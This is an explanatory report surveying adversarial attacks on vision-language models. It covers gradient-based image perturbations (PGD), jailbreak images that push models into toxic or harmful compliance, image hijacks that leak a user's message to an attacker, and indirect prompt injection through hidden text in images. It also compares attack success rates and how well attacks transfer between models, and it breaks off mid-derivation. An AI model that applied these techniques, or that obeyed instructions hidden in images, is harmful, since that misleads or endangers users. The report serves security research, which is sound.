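# Black-box attacks on large vision-language models: why attackers need less access, and why transferability matters

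## Vision-language models, attackers' access and the claim of a shift

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a kitchen and ask what is on the stove. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do this, and so can models that anyone can download, such as LLaVA. People also use VLMs to caption pictures, and developers are trying them in medical imaging, content moderation and self-driving cars.

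Attackers can make these models go wrong through the image. Some attacks change the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the attacker calculates these changes from the model's internal numbers. Other attacks need only the access any customer has. The attacker writes words into a picture or draws a diagram, and relies on the model to read it. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) predict a shift towards attacks that need no inside knowledge, which they say transfer better between models and need fewer resources. Testing these claims requires agreement on what counts as inside knowledge, what counts as success, and what it means for an attack to transfer.

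### From picture to answer

Most VLMs consist of three networks joined end to end. The vision encoder comes first and turns the image into lists of numbers. CLIP, the best-known encoder, exists in a version called ViT-L/14, which cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one list per square, so 256 lists for an image 224 pixels on a side. A connector then converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives words. In LLaVA the connector is a single linear layer, while BLIP-2 uses a larger network, the Q-Former, that condenses the image into fewer lists. The language model takes the converted image together with the user's text and writes the answer piece by piece. In symbols, with x for the image, t for the text and y for the answer:

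y = L( C( V(x) ), t )

Here V is the vision encoder, C the connector and L the language model. This simplifies a formula in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which also allows for a separate text encoder.

An attacker can make smaller changes to an image than to text, and many more of them. Altering a sentence means swapping whole words or characters, which a reader may notice. A small photograph holds over a hundred thousand brightness values, each of which can be changed slightly, so an attacker can use calculus to find a combination of adjustments that changes the model's answer. Ye and colleagues call this continuous, high-dimensional input a weak link that text-only models do not have.

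Training a good encoder is expensive, and developers of open models have mostly reused existing ones. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists thirteen models that attack papers commonly use. Five of them use the encoder EVA ViT-g and four use CLIP's ViT-L, so an attacker who finds a weakness in one of these encoders may have found it in every model built on that encoder. Some of the models also share a language model or training data. Six of the thirteen run on some version of Vicuna. LLaVA's developers released about 150,000 examples of questions and answers about images, and InstructBLIP's developers also trained on them.

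Newer models share encoders less often. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which both use CLIP's ViT-L/14, alongside Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, which each have their own encoder design. Outsiders can't tell how much the commercial models overlap. Dai and colleagues leave the encoder and connector blank for GPT-4V and Gemini because the companies have not disclosed them. Results from 2023 and 2024, when half the field used CLIP, may make transfer between models look easier than it is now.

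An open VLM's safety training usually comes from its language model. The developer takes a language model that already refuses harmful text requests, attaches a vision encoder, and tunes the combination on images with questions and answers. This tuning commonly changes only the connector and the language model, while the encoder stays frozen. Ye and colleagues see two problems with this approach. The encoder never receives safety training, so it has no built-in defense against a hostile image. The tuning can also weaken refusals that the language model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, which gets worse as the developer updates more of the model's parameters.

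The survey cites some evidence for this. Zong and colleagues, who built a safety dataset called VLGuard, found that adding vision substantially weakened a model's safety, and that removing harmful examples from the tuning data restored only part of it. Another group found that VLMs that answered unsafely with an image present tended to become safe again when the image was removed. Video seems to have a similar effect. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 11,400 video-query pairs and found that adding the video lowered safety performance by 34.2% on average. That figure is only suggestive here because it comes from video models rather than image models. It is hard to say how far any of this applies to the leading commercial systems, since their makers do not publish the full training recipe.

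### What an attacker may want

An attacker may simply want the model to misreport what it sees. Take a photograph of a cat on a sofa. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and the attacker is content if the model reports a dog, or a cushion. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, say "a bowl of fruit on a table", and fails if the model reports anything else. Dai and colleagues write both as optimisation problems. Let δ be the change to the image, y the correct answer, y* the attacker's chosen answer, M the whole model, and Loss a measure of how far the model is from giving a particular answer:

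- targeted: choose δ to minimise Loss( M(x + δ, t), y* )
- untargeted: choose δ to maximise Loss( M(x + δ, t), y )

In both cases, the size of δ must stay below a limit ε so that a person still sees a cat. The targeted version is much harder because only one of the many wrong answers counts as a success.

A jailbreak aims instead to get content that safety training should make the model refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a homework tutor never to give finished answers. A student who uploads a picture that gets the tutor to write out the whole worksheet has jailbroken it, in a small way. The model may understand the picture correctly, and many jailbreaks depend on this. The limit ε is often unnecessary too, because the attacker is the one uploading the image and has nobody to hide it from.

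An attacker can hide instructions in an image that someone else will give to an AI assistant, which makes that user the victim. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to compare three restaurants from photographs of their menus, and one owner has printed an instruction in pale grey on white for AI systems to recommend the soup. The traveller doesn't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it and recommends the soup. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It requires no forbidden content, only a model that follows instructions found in the material it was supposed to read. Unlike a jailbreaker, who can target one service with one account, the restaurant owner can't choose which assistant the traveller uses or what the traveller asks, so the attack has to work across models and questions.

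### What an attacker knows

Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows about the target. Ye and colleagues write this knowledge as a set K:

- white-box: K = { x, y, θ, A, ∇Loss }
- grey-box: K = { x, y, A }
- black-box: K = { (x, f(x)) }

A white-box attacker can see the model's inputs and outputs, its weights θ, its architecture A (the plan of the network's layers) and the gradients ∇Loss, which the attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights or gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can have white-box access to LLaVA, but barring a leak, only a company's own staff can have it to a commercial assistant.

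The boundaries between white-box, grey-box and black-box access are not fully settled. In the part of its taxonomy that covers predictive AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) expects a white-box attacker to know the training data as well as the model and its parameters. An attacker who lacks only the data counts as grey-box. Read strictly, this definition would make many "white-box" attacks on open VLMs grey-box, because developers often release the weights without the full training set. Black-box access also varies. Some services return confidence scores with an answer, which the attacker can use to improve the attack step by step, while others return only the answer. In the strictest setting, the attacker gets no feedback, so the attack has to work on the first try.

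The most important disagreement here concerns surrogate models. Suppose an attacker wants to fool a commercial assistant but knows nothing about the model behind it. The attacker downloads CLIP, computes a perturbation on it with full access to its weights, and uploads the altered image to the assistant.

Ye and colleagues classify such attacks as grey-box, on the grounds that the attacker exploits structural knowledge, namely which encoder the target uses. That fits well when the target is LLaVA, whose encoder is CLIP, but not for other attacks in their survey. Under the grey-box heading they discuss a 2023 attack by Zhao and colleagues for "adversaries with only black-box system access", and another by Dong and colleagues on Google's Bard chatbot, which they call "a black-box model". Liu and colleagues also classify surrogates as grey-box, then mention substitute models again among their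 black-box tools.

Dai and colleagues, whose survey appeared in the same month as Ye and colleagues', take the opposite view and count surrogate-based attacks as one of two kinds of black-box attack, the other being attacks that query the target repeatedly. NIST also lists transfer from another model among black-box methods. Papers from 2026 tend to follow this usage. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) calls its subject "transfer-based black-box attacks", and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) has "black-box" in its subtitle. The literature on older image–text matching models follows it too. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) presents surrogates as a way to work without access to the target.

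The wider usage is better because it describes the attacker's access to the target model and does not depend on whether the attacker guessed its encoder correctly. This report therefore uses "black-box" for any attack made without the target's weights or gradients, including surrogate-based attacks. It uses "capability-based" for the group that Ye and colleagues call black-box, because these attacks use readable content and rely on some skill of the model, such as reading text.

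The meaning of a shift towards black-box attacks depends on how the term is defined. The narrow definition makes it a shift from pixel noise to readable content, whereas the wide one also covers attackers who give up all access to the target but keep using pixel noise.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. For n attempts, each with a text Tᵢ, an image Iᵢ and the model's response Rᵢ:

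ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( Tᵢ, Iᵢ, Rᵢ )

J is 1 if the judge counts the response as a success for the attacker and 0 if not. If 30 of 200 images get the model to describe a bowl of fruit, the ASR is 15%.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the judge, J. For jailbreaks, Ye and colleagues describe four kinds: a rule that searches for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry", human raters, a classifier fine-tuned for the task, and a general model such as GPT-4 with a scoring guide. The rule is cheap but crude, and it counts a rambling non-answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal. Human raters judge better but cost more and disagree with each other. Fine-tuned classifiers are less reliable on material unlike their training data, and GPT-4 has its own biases and hallucinates. With any of these judges, the formula counts a vague pointer to a book as one success, the same as a complete set of instructions.

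The choice of requests matters as much. Ye and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 5,040 image–text pairs in thirteen categories. With computer-generated images, the ASR was 4.10% for economic harm and 99.08% for health consultation, presumably because the benchmark counts even an ordinary helpful answer to a health question as unsafe. The average over all categories was 45.37%, far from both figures. Similar average ASRs in two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers used different requests.

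Transferability is how well an attack made for one model works on models it was not made for. Write xᵢᴬ for the i-th image that an attacker made using model A. Transfer to model B is then the ASR of those same images on B:

transfer from A to B = (1/n) × Σ J( response of B to xᵢᴬ )

Universality is how well one attack works across many inputs or requests on the same model. Here the attacker fixes a single change δ and applies it to everything:

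universality on A = (1/n) × Σ J( response of A to xᵢ + δ )

For jailbreaks, universality means that one image works with many different requests, while transferability means that an attack works on other models. An attack can have either property without the other. An image that gets LLaVA to answer a hundred different requests it should refuse, but has no effect on Qwen, is universal but does not transfer. If an alteration fools five models but works only on one photograph of a cat, it transfers but is not universal. NIST describes attacks with both properties, in which small perturbations developed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for image classifiers caused errors when added to most images and also worked on other network designs. Some papers also use "transferability" to mean that an altered image keeps working when the user changes the question, which can be tested on a single model.

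### The claim and the table behind it

The passage that predicts the shift stands in section 7.1 of the survey by Ye and colleagues, in a list of future trends. It makes four assertions:

1. White-box attacks need extensive knowledge of the target, which limits where anyone can use them, and a lot of computation.
2. Black-box attacks exploit what VLMs do well: optical character recognition (OCR, reading text in images), logical reasoning, associative memory, and multimodal integration, meaning the combining of image with text.
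3. Working this way, without access to the model's architecture, improves transferability and saves resources.
4. Prompt-based defences, which add safety instructions to the input, often stop such attacks.

That passage uses "black-box" in the narrow sense. Its examples are all capability-based, including FigStep, which writes a request into a picture. Two of the examples seem to have the wrong labels. For logical reasoning, the passage cites a method that the survey earlier describes as having the model play a character shown in the image. For associative memory, it cites a method that turns requests into flowcharts, which looks more like logical reasoning. The two citations may have been swapped. If so, "associative memory" means that a pictured character leads the model to recall everything it has learned about people of that type.

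The passage includes no measurement of cost and no experiment comparing how well the two kinds of attack transfer. The closest thing to evidence is the survey's Table 2, which lists 28 attacks on finished models, sorts them by the attacker's access, and marks each as transferable or not.

| Access level in the survey | Type of attack | Methods | Marked transferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Mostly perturbations computed on the target | 14 | 4 |
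| Grey-box | Computed on a surrogate | 7 | 7 |
| Black-box | Capability-based or otherwise prompt-based | 7 | 7 |

The pattern looks strong, at four of fourteen against fourteen of fourteen, and a closer reading makes white-box attacks look even worse. The survey's text describes two of the four white-box methods with a tick, CroPA and CIA, as working across prompts, not across models. A third, HADES, has GPT-4V and Gemini Pro among its listed victims, but it combines a perturbation with written words and a generated picture, so the perturbation may have had little to do with its success there. Bailey and colleagues' "image hijacks" get no tick, although the survey credits them with "enhanced context transferability". The column evidently mixes different properties and does not apply any of them consistently.

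The table supports the third assertion less than the totals suggest. All seven surrogate-based attacks have a tick, but this is almost inevitable, because an attack computed on one model for use on another has to transfer to work at all. Most of the seven are pixel perturbations, the technique that capability-based methods are supposed to improve on. Going by the ticks alone, readable content has no advantage over noise computed to transfer. Some of the missing ticks may also mean only that nobody tested for transfer, since a researcher who wants to show that LLaVA's weights can be used to attack it has no particular reason to try the image on a second model.

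The ticks also don't show success rates, so an attack that worked on its second model one time in twenty could get the same tick as one that worked nineteen times in twenty.

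## Attacks computed from the model's own gradients

Nearly all the white-box methods that Ye and colleagues list follow one procedure. The attacker picks an answer, measures how far the model is from giving it, changes each pixel in the direction that narrows the gap, and repeats. This procedure is older than VLMs. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that white-box jailbreaks often reuse attacks first built for image classifiers and object detectors.

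### Following the gradient

A VLM assigns a probability to every possible next piece of its answer. An attacker who wants the answer y* can therefore feed y* to the model and look up the probability of each piece, given the image, the question and the pieces before it. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

Loss( M(x, t), y* ) = − Σ log p( y*ₗ | y*₁ … y*ₗ₋₁, x, t )

A loss near zero means that the model is almost certain to give y*. The attacker then computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the language model, the connector and the vision encoder to the pixels. For each brightness value in the image, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

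Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient once, moving every value by the whole budget ε in the helpful direction. The standard method today takes many smaller steps and is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adapted here to a targeted attack on a VLM, each step is:

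xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ − α × sign( ∇ₓ Loss( M(xₖ, t), y* ) ) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component. The clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. For an untargeted attack, the minus becomes a plus and the correct answer y replaces y*.

A toy model takes three pixels as input and answers either "cat" or "bowl of fruit". Its score is 0.2 × (pixel 1) − 0.3 × (pixel 2) + 0.1 × (pixel 3), and a positive score means "bowl of fruit". An attacker who wants that answer changes each pixel by 4 brightness levels per step, staying within 10 levels of its original value. The gradient's signs show that pixels 1 and 3 should go up and pixel 2 should go down.

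| Step | Pixels | Score | Probability of "bowl of fruit" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100, 150, 200 | −5.0 | 0.7% | 5.01 |
| 1 | 104, 146, 204 | −2.6 | 6.9% | 2.67 |
| 2 | 108, 142, 208 | −0.2 | 45.0% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 110, 140, 210 | +1.0 | 73.1% | 0.31 |

The third step would have moved each pixel 12 levels from its original value, so the clip function limited the change to 10, which was still enough to change the model's answer.

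With only three pixels, the attacker needs to change each by about 8 levels. Real images have far more pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is the main reason tiny changes work. If a score depends on n values with average weight m, moving each value by ε in the right direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. Changing each pixel by one level moves the toy score by 0.6 with three pixels, but would move it by 60 with 300 pixels of the same average weight. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

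Deep networks are not simple weighted sums, so a gradient is accurate only close to the image where the attacker computed it, and PGD recomputes it at every step. PGD could still get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this on small image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at different altered images, but all had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Nobody has shown the same for a VLM with billions of parameters, but most of the VLM studies below use PGD or a close variant.

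### Why pixels are easier to search than words

An attacker can change a pixel by a small amount but has to replace a word whole. The attacker can still use a gradient to choose promising replacement words, but then has to try them, and a swap that looked promising may weaken the attack.

Images also give the attacker more possible inputs than text does. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared an image with text that takes up the same number of positions in the language model's input. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, an image of 224 by 224 pixels occupies 32 positions. Its pixels can take about 10^362,507 combinations of values, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow at most 10^128. When Qi and colleagues optimised both for the same goal, the text attack took about twelve times as much computation and still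 ended with a higher loss than an image attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

None of this shows that language models resist hostile text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran existing text attacks against Vicuna, a language model tuned to refuse harmful requests, and the best attack succeeded 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases on the older model GPT-2 for which they had already found a solution by brute force. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and only 30.6% when it was allowed to change ten times as many words. Because the attacks missed solutions known to exist, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would break text-only models too.

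The following month, Zou and colleagues published a stronger text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). In later comparisons, it came close to image attacks on some tasks and fell far short on others. Part of images' advantage in the 2023 results therefore came from poor search methods for text, and Qi and colleagues warned that better methods might narrow the gap.

### Forcing a chosen answer

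Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, studied attacks on OpenFlamingo in which an honest user asks about a picture that someone else has altered very slightly. Researchers usually write the limit on such changes as a fraction of 255, the highest brightness value, so 1/255 means each pixel value can change by at most one level. At that limit, 51.66% of images made the model output, word for word, a short caption telling the user to reset a password. At 4/255, all of them did. A longer false caption about vaccination had a success rate of 4% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255.

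The targeted attack succeeded far more often when it ran for more steps. On 100 images at 1/255, its success rate rose from 12% after 100 steps to 83% after 5,000. Untargeted attacks needed far fewer steps. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures how closely they match human captions, was roughly half as high after ten steps as after one. With 500 steps at 4/255, the score fell to 1.69, from 84.01 on unaltered images. This was lower than the 3.01 scored by human captions randomly assigned to the wrong images. The model described one altered photograph of elephants standing in a line as a kitten.

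Each of these images had to work with only one prompt. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask can instead search for a single image that lowers the total loss over many different questions. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) did this on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, optimising on tens of thousands of ordinary instructions and testing on 1,000 others. One attack made the model output a fixed sentence whatever the user asked. Another made it copy the user's message into an email command addressed to the attacker. For a third attack, a jailbreak, they optimised on harmful requests and tested on 100 new ones.

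| Largest change per value | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| GCG (text, no image) | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

Success rises sharply when the perturbation limit increases from 2/255 to 4/255, whereas Schlarmann and Hein often succeeded at 1/255. The models differ, but the likelier reason is that an image that must work for any question needs a larger perturbation than one that must work for a single prompt. The text attack nearly matched the images on jailbreaks but failed on tasks that require exact wording. In the fixed-sentence test, most of its outputs contained the sentence but failed the strict scoring because stray words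 followed it.

Bailey and colleagues also made LLaVA answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They first gave it a written instruction to treat the tower as being there and recorded the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Then they optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. Given the image, LLaVA named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower, so the effect went beyond repeating one sentence. The attack succeeded on 85% of 20 test questions when changes to the image were unlimited, 40% when they were limited to 32/255 and 5% when they were limited to 8/255. Bailey and colleagues claim that all four of their attack types succeed more than 80% of the time, but for disinformation this holds only when changes to the image are unlimited.

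An attacker can pursue other goals by changing only the loss function. Ye and colleagues describe images that make a model generate text almost endlessly, and others that make it misidentify one object while still recognising the rest of the scene.

### From chosen words to jailbreaks

Carlini and colleagues used the same method against safety training. They computed images that made the model begin its reply with a particular toxic phrase, and succeeded in every case on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They set no meaningful limit on how much the images could change, but the changes were small, and smallest for LLaVA. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the average distortions they report differ by a factor of only three to four and a half.

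The 100% success rate was measured with a lenient judge, which counted a reply as a success if the chosen word appeared anywhere in it. In one of the text-only tests, Vicuna produced an insult and then added that it was kidding, and the reply still passed. The result shows that an attacker can dictate a few words, but it is weaker evidence that the model will go on to help with a harmful task.

Qi and colleagues tested whether an image optimised to produce one set of harmful sentences would also make a model comply with other harmful requests. They optimised a single image to make 66 derogatory sentences more probable, with no user request, and then paired it with 40 harmful requests, most of them on other subjects. People judged the replies. With an ordinary picture of a panda, MiniGPT-4 complied in 50.1% of attempts at requests about violence and crime. Altering the picture by at most 16/255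 raised this to 80.0%. For disinformation, compliance rose from 48.9% to 58.9% at that budget, and to 91.1% with no limit on the alteration. The image therefore did more than make the model repeat the 66 sentences. The high compliance rates with the ordinary picture also show that MiniGPT-4's refusals were already weak.

*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) also found that one image worked across many requests. Optimising one image on several requests together was more effective than computing a separate image for each.

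These attacks minimise a loss that only approximates the attacker's goal, so a lower loss does not always mean a more successful attack. In Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the success rate fell to 64% when they removed the limit on changes to the image. They suspect that the image had become too good at producing the expected opening of a compliant answer, and that the model then failed to address the request. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, found two versions of this problem on MiniGPT-4. Images optimised for toxic sentences, as in Qi and colleagues' method, produced toxic text that strayed from the request, while images optimised for agreement produced a willing opening followed by harmless content.

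Wang and colleagues combined the two goals, first optimising an image for toxic text and then adjusting it for agreement together with a string of near-gibberish added to the user's request. They judged the replies to 100 new requests by hand and counted only relevant, useful answers as successes:

| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 37% |
| Text only (GCG) | 50% |
| Image only, toxic sentences | 64% |
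| Image only, agreement | 83% |
| Image only, both goals | 89% |
| Image and text, agreement | 92% |
| Image and text, both goals | 96% |

Adding text to the image raised the success rate from 89% to 96%, a modest gain for a test of this size. The text does seem to contribute something that a second image would not. When Wang and colleagues replaced the text with a second optimised image, success on another set of disinformation requests fell from 95.6% to 68.9%, even though the image gave them more positions to work with. With two images, the model often just agreed twice, or agreed and stopped.

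### What the refusals did not cover

Together, these studies established that safety training in the language model does not protect the image channel. One reason to expect this, described in the previous section, is that tuning a language model for images can weaken its refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because MiniGPT-4 leaves its language model, Vicuna, frozen. It keeps all of Vicuna's refusals when there is no image, yet an altered image still got past them.

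Stronger training on text reduced toxic output but did not prevent the attack. LLaMA-2-Chat had been trained extensively on human feedback, and Qi and colleagues considered it the best-aligned open language model of its time. Given an ordinary image, a version of LLaVA built on it produced toxic text for 9.2% of a set of provocative prompts, compared with 34.8% for MiniGPT-4. An image computed for LLaVA raised its rate to 52.3%. Some lawmakers were hearing proposals to write training on human feedback into the EU's AI Act, and Qi and colleagues cautioned that the effects of such training on text do not automatically extend to images.

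The evidence comes from open models of 2023 and 2024 whose safety training was mostly or entirely in text, so it does not establish how well a model resists after safety training on images. Audio inputs are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 attack by Geng and colleagues that hides instructions in optimised audio or images by moving the model's internal representation of the input close to that of the written instruction. Bailey and colleagues had tried the same idea with images on LLaVA but could not get the representations close enough to affect the model's behaviour.

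### What the attacker has to have

PGD needs the target's full weights because the gradient passes through every layer. It also needs much more memory than ordinary use, because the attacker must store each layer's intermediate results until the backward calculation reaches that layer. Wang et al. and Bailey et al. used data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory for models that are small by today's standards. Schlarmann and Hein stopped most of their attacks at 500 steps because they lacked the computing resources for more.

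An attacker without the weights can try an image computed on another model, but these studies found little evidence that this works. Qi and colleagues had partial success. In their best results from several images for each pair of models, an image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-sentence images scored 0% when transferred from LLaVA to BLIP-2 or from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together scored 99.8% and 80.6% on those models, but 0% on BLIP-2. Wang and colleagues list poor transfer as a limitation of their method. Schlarmann and Hein attacked only OpenFlamingo, and Carlini and colleagues computed their images separately for each model.

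An attacker can reuse a universal image across requests, but has to compute a new one for each new goal and usually for each new model. For example, a restaurant owner who wants an assistant to recommend the soup this week and the pie next week would have to compute two images.

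## Why an image that breaks one model often fails on another

The white-box studies of 2023 and 2024 mostly treated transfer as a secondary question, and each tested its images on only two or three other models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) made transfer the main question and tested more than 40 open VLMs. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model but almost never another.

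### Over forty models, almost no transfer

Most of the models belong to Prismatic, a suite of VLMs with different vision encoders, language models and training data. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 of their own by pairing six language models with three encoder designs. Many of these models differ in only one part, so an experimenter can test whether sharing that part helps an image transfer.

For each attack, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image on a set of harmful requests, then tested it on requests they had held back. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how harmful it was and how much it would help someone with a harmful aim. Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0% to 100%, so a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of attempts succeeded. This scoring is stricter than only checking whether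 the model refused.

Researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Each attack succeeded within 500 steps, whether or not the model's language model had been through safety training. The resulting images had little or no effect on other models. This held whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, whether the attack started from a photograph or random noise, and for all three sets of requests used. The target models were not especially well defended, since none of the Prismatic models had safety training on images.

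Attackers often try to improve transfer by optimising an image on several models at once, hoping that it will also work on a new one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, and the loss ended up equally low. This suggests that the extra models did not force the search towards a general weakness, which should have made the task harder.

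Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of ways an image can vary. They roughly estimate that the images they used can take about 10^2,000,000 different forms, compared with at most about 10^100 for a text suffix, the string that GCG adds to a request. One image can therefore hold eight unrelated solutions, one for each model in the group, and adding a ninth model would only add a ninth solution.

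### How similar the models have to be

To find out when an image does transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four VLMs that started from identical encoders, language models and connectors. One was trained only on LLaVA's instruction data, and the other three on the same data plus one or two further datasets. An image optimised on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, so even a change in training data made the attack much less effective.

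The attack also weakened as the model trained further on the same data. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later checkpoints (saved copies) of that model. By the time the model had gone through the data three times, the image scored about 40%, compared with about 30% for the model without an attack.

In one experiment, a small difference in training stopped an image from transferring. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together in a single stage. The two procedures give equally capable models. Schaeffer and colleagues started two VLMs from the same parts, trained one in a single stage and the other in two, and found that an image made to attack the single-stage model had no effect on the two-stage one. The language model stays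 frozen during the extra stage, so that stage mainly gives the connector a different starting point for joint training. They concluded that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

Optimising an image on a group of models worked much better when all of them resembled the target. Schaeffer and colleagues took the nine near-identical VLMs from these experiments, set one aside as the target and optimised images on one, two or eight of the others. Transfer improved as they used more models, and with eight the score on the target came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, and images optimised on all eight of the others still did not work on it.

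Someone attacking a commercial assistant would rarely have eight near-copies of the model behind it. Having them is more realistic when a company builds its product on an open VLM, because the attacker can download the same model and fine-tune several versions. Schaeffer and colleagues had no mathematical definition of "highly similar" and could not say in advance how similar the models must be for an attack to transfer.

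### Conflicting evidence on transfer

*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, by Niu and colleagues, reports the opposite result. They optimised images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and found that the images also jailbroke four other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues are unsure why the findings differ but suggest several reasons, most of which concern measurement.

Niu and colleagues only checked answers for stock refusals, so nonsense could count as a successful attack. They reported no success rate for the target models without an attack. Their reported rate for LLaVA, about 25%, is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw from their own models with no hostile image. Many of the differences in Niu and colleagues' results were around five percentage points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores move by ten points from random sampling alone. Schaeffer and colleagues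 also submitted, with no image, a request that Niu and colleagues had used to illustrate transfer to LLaVA, and got almost the same answer.

These objections leave the claim of transfer poorly supported, though they do not prove that Niu and colleagues' images had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the standard method for making a universal jailbreak image does not produce a transferable one. They say that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible. Huang, Erfani and colleagues, in *X-Transfer Attacks*, later built a single perturbation that deceives several CLIP encoders and VLMs that use them.

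All of these models use a connector, but a fusion model such as Meta's Chameleon does not. It converts an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model splits text into pieces, and processes image and text tokens in one network. The conversion picks the nearest vocabulary entry, so it has no usable gradient. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* by optimising the image with a smooth approximation of the conversion.

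The attack images transferred poorly between the fusion models tested. Part of the failure may come from using a smooth approximation in place of the model's normal image conversion. If an image works only with the approximation, it fails even on the original model under normal conversion, so there is no successful attack to transfer.

### Two networks that agree on everything

Text suffixes often transfer between language models, and altered images often transfer between image classifiers, but altered images often fail to transfer between VLMs, which combine language and vision. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers an explanation that Gupta and colleagues first proposed in 2025. It distinguishes attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representation, the lists of numbers it computes from the input. Two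 models can give the same answers while using different internal numbers, so a change designed for one model's numbers is meaningless in the other's.

They prove this for a simple case. Suppose network A turns an input x into a list of H numbers, written φ(x), and then computes a score using a list of weights w:

score of A = w · φ(x)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. A high score could mean, for instance, that the network answers "bowl of fruit".

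Network B is a rotated copy of A. A rotation Q turns every list of numbers, seen as an arrow in H-dimensional space, without changing any arrow's length or the angle between any two arrows. B stores Q⁻¹φ(x) where A stores φ(x), and its weights are Q⁻¹w. The dot product depends only on lengths and angles, so the rotation cancels out:

score of B = (Q⁻¹w) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = score of A

The two networks therefore give the same score for every possible input, and nobody could tell them apart by using them.

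Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. A and B compute the same function, so both scores change by the same amount and the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker can reach inside the network and add a list of numbers d to the representation. In A this changes the score by w · d. If the length of d may not exceed ε, the best choice is to point d in the same direction as w, which raises the score by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. When the attacker adds the same d to B's representation, the score changes by (Q⁻¹w) · d, which equals w · (Qd). Dividing the change in B by the change in A gives the transfer ratio:

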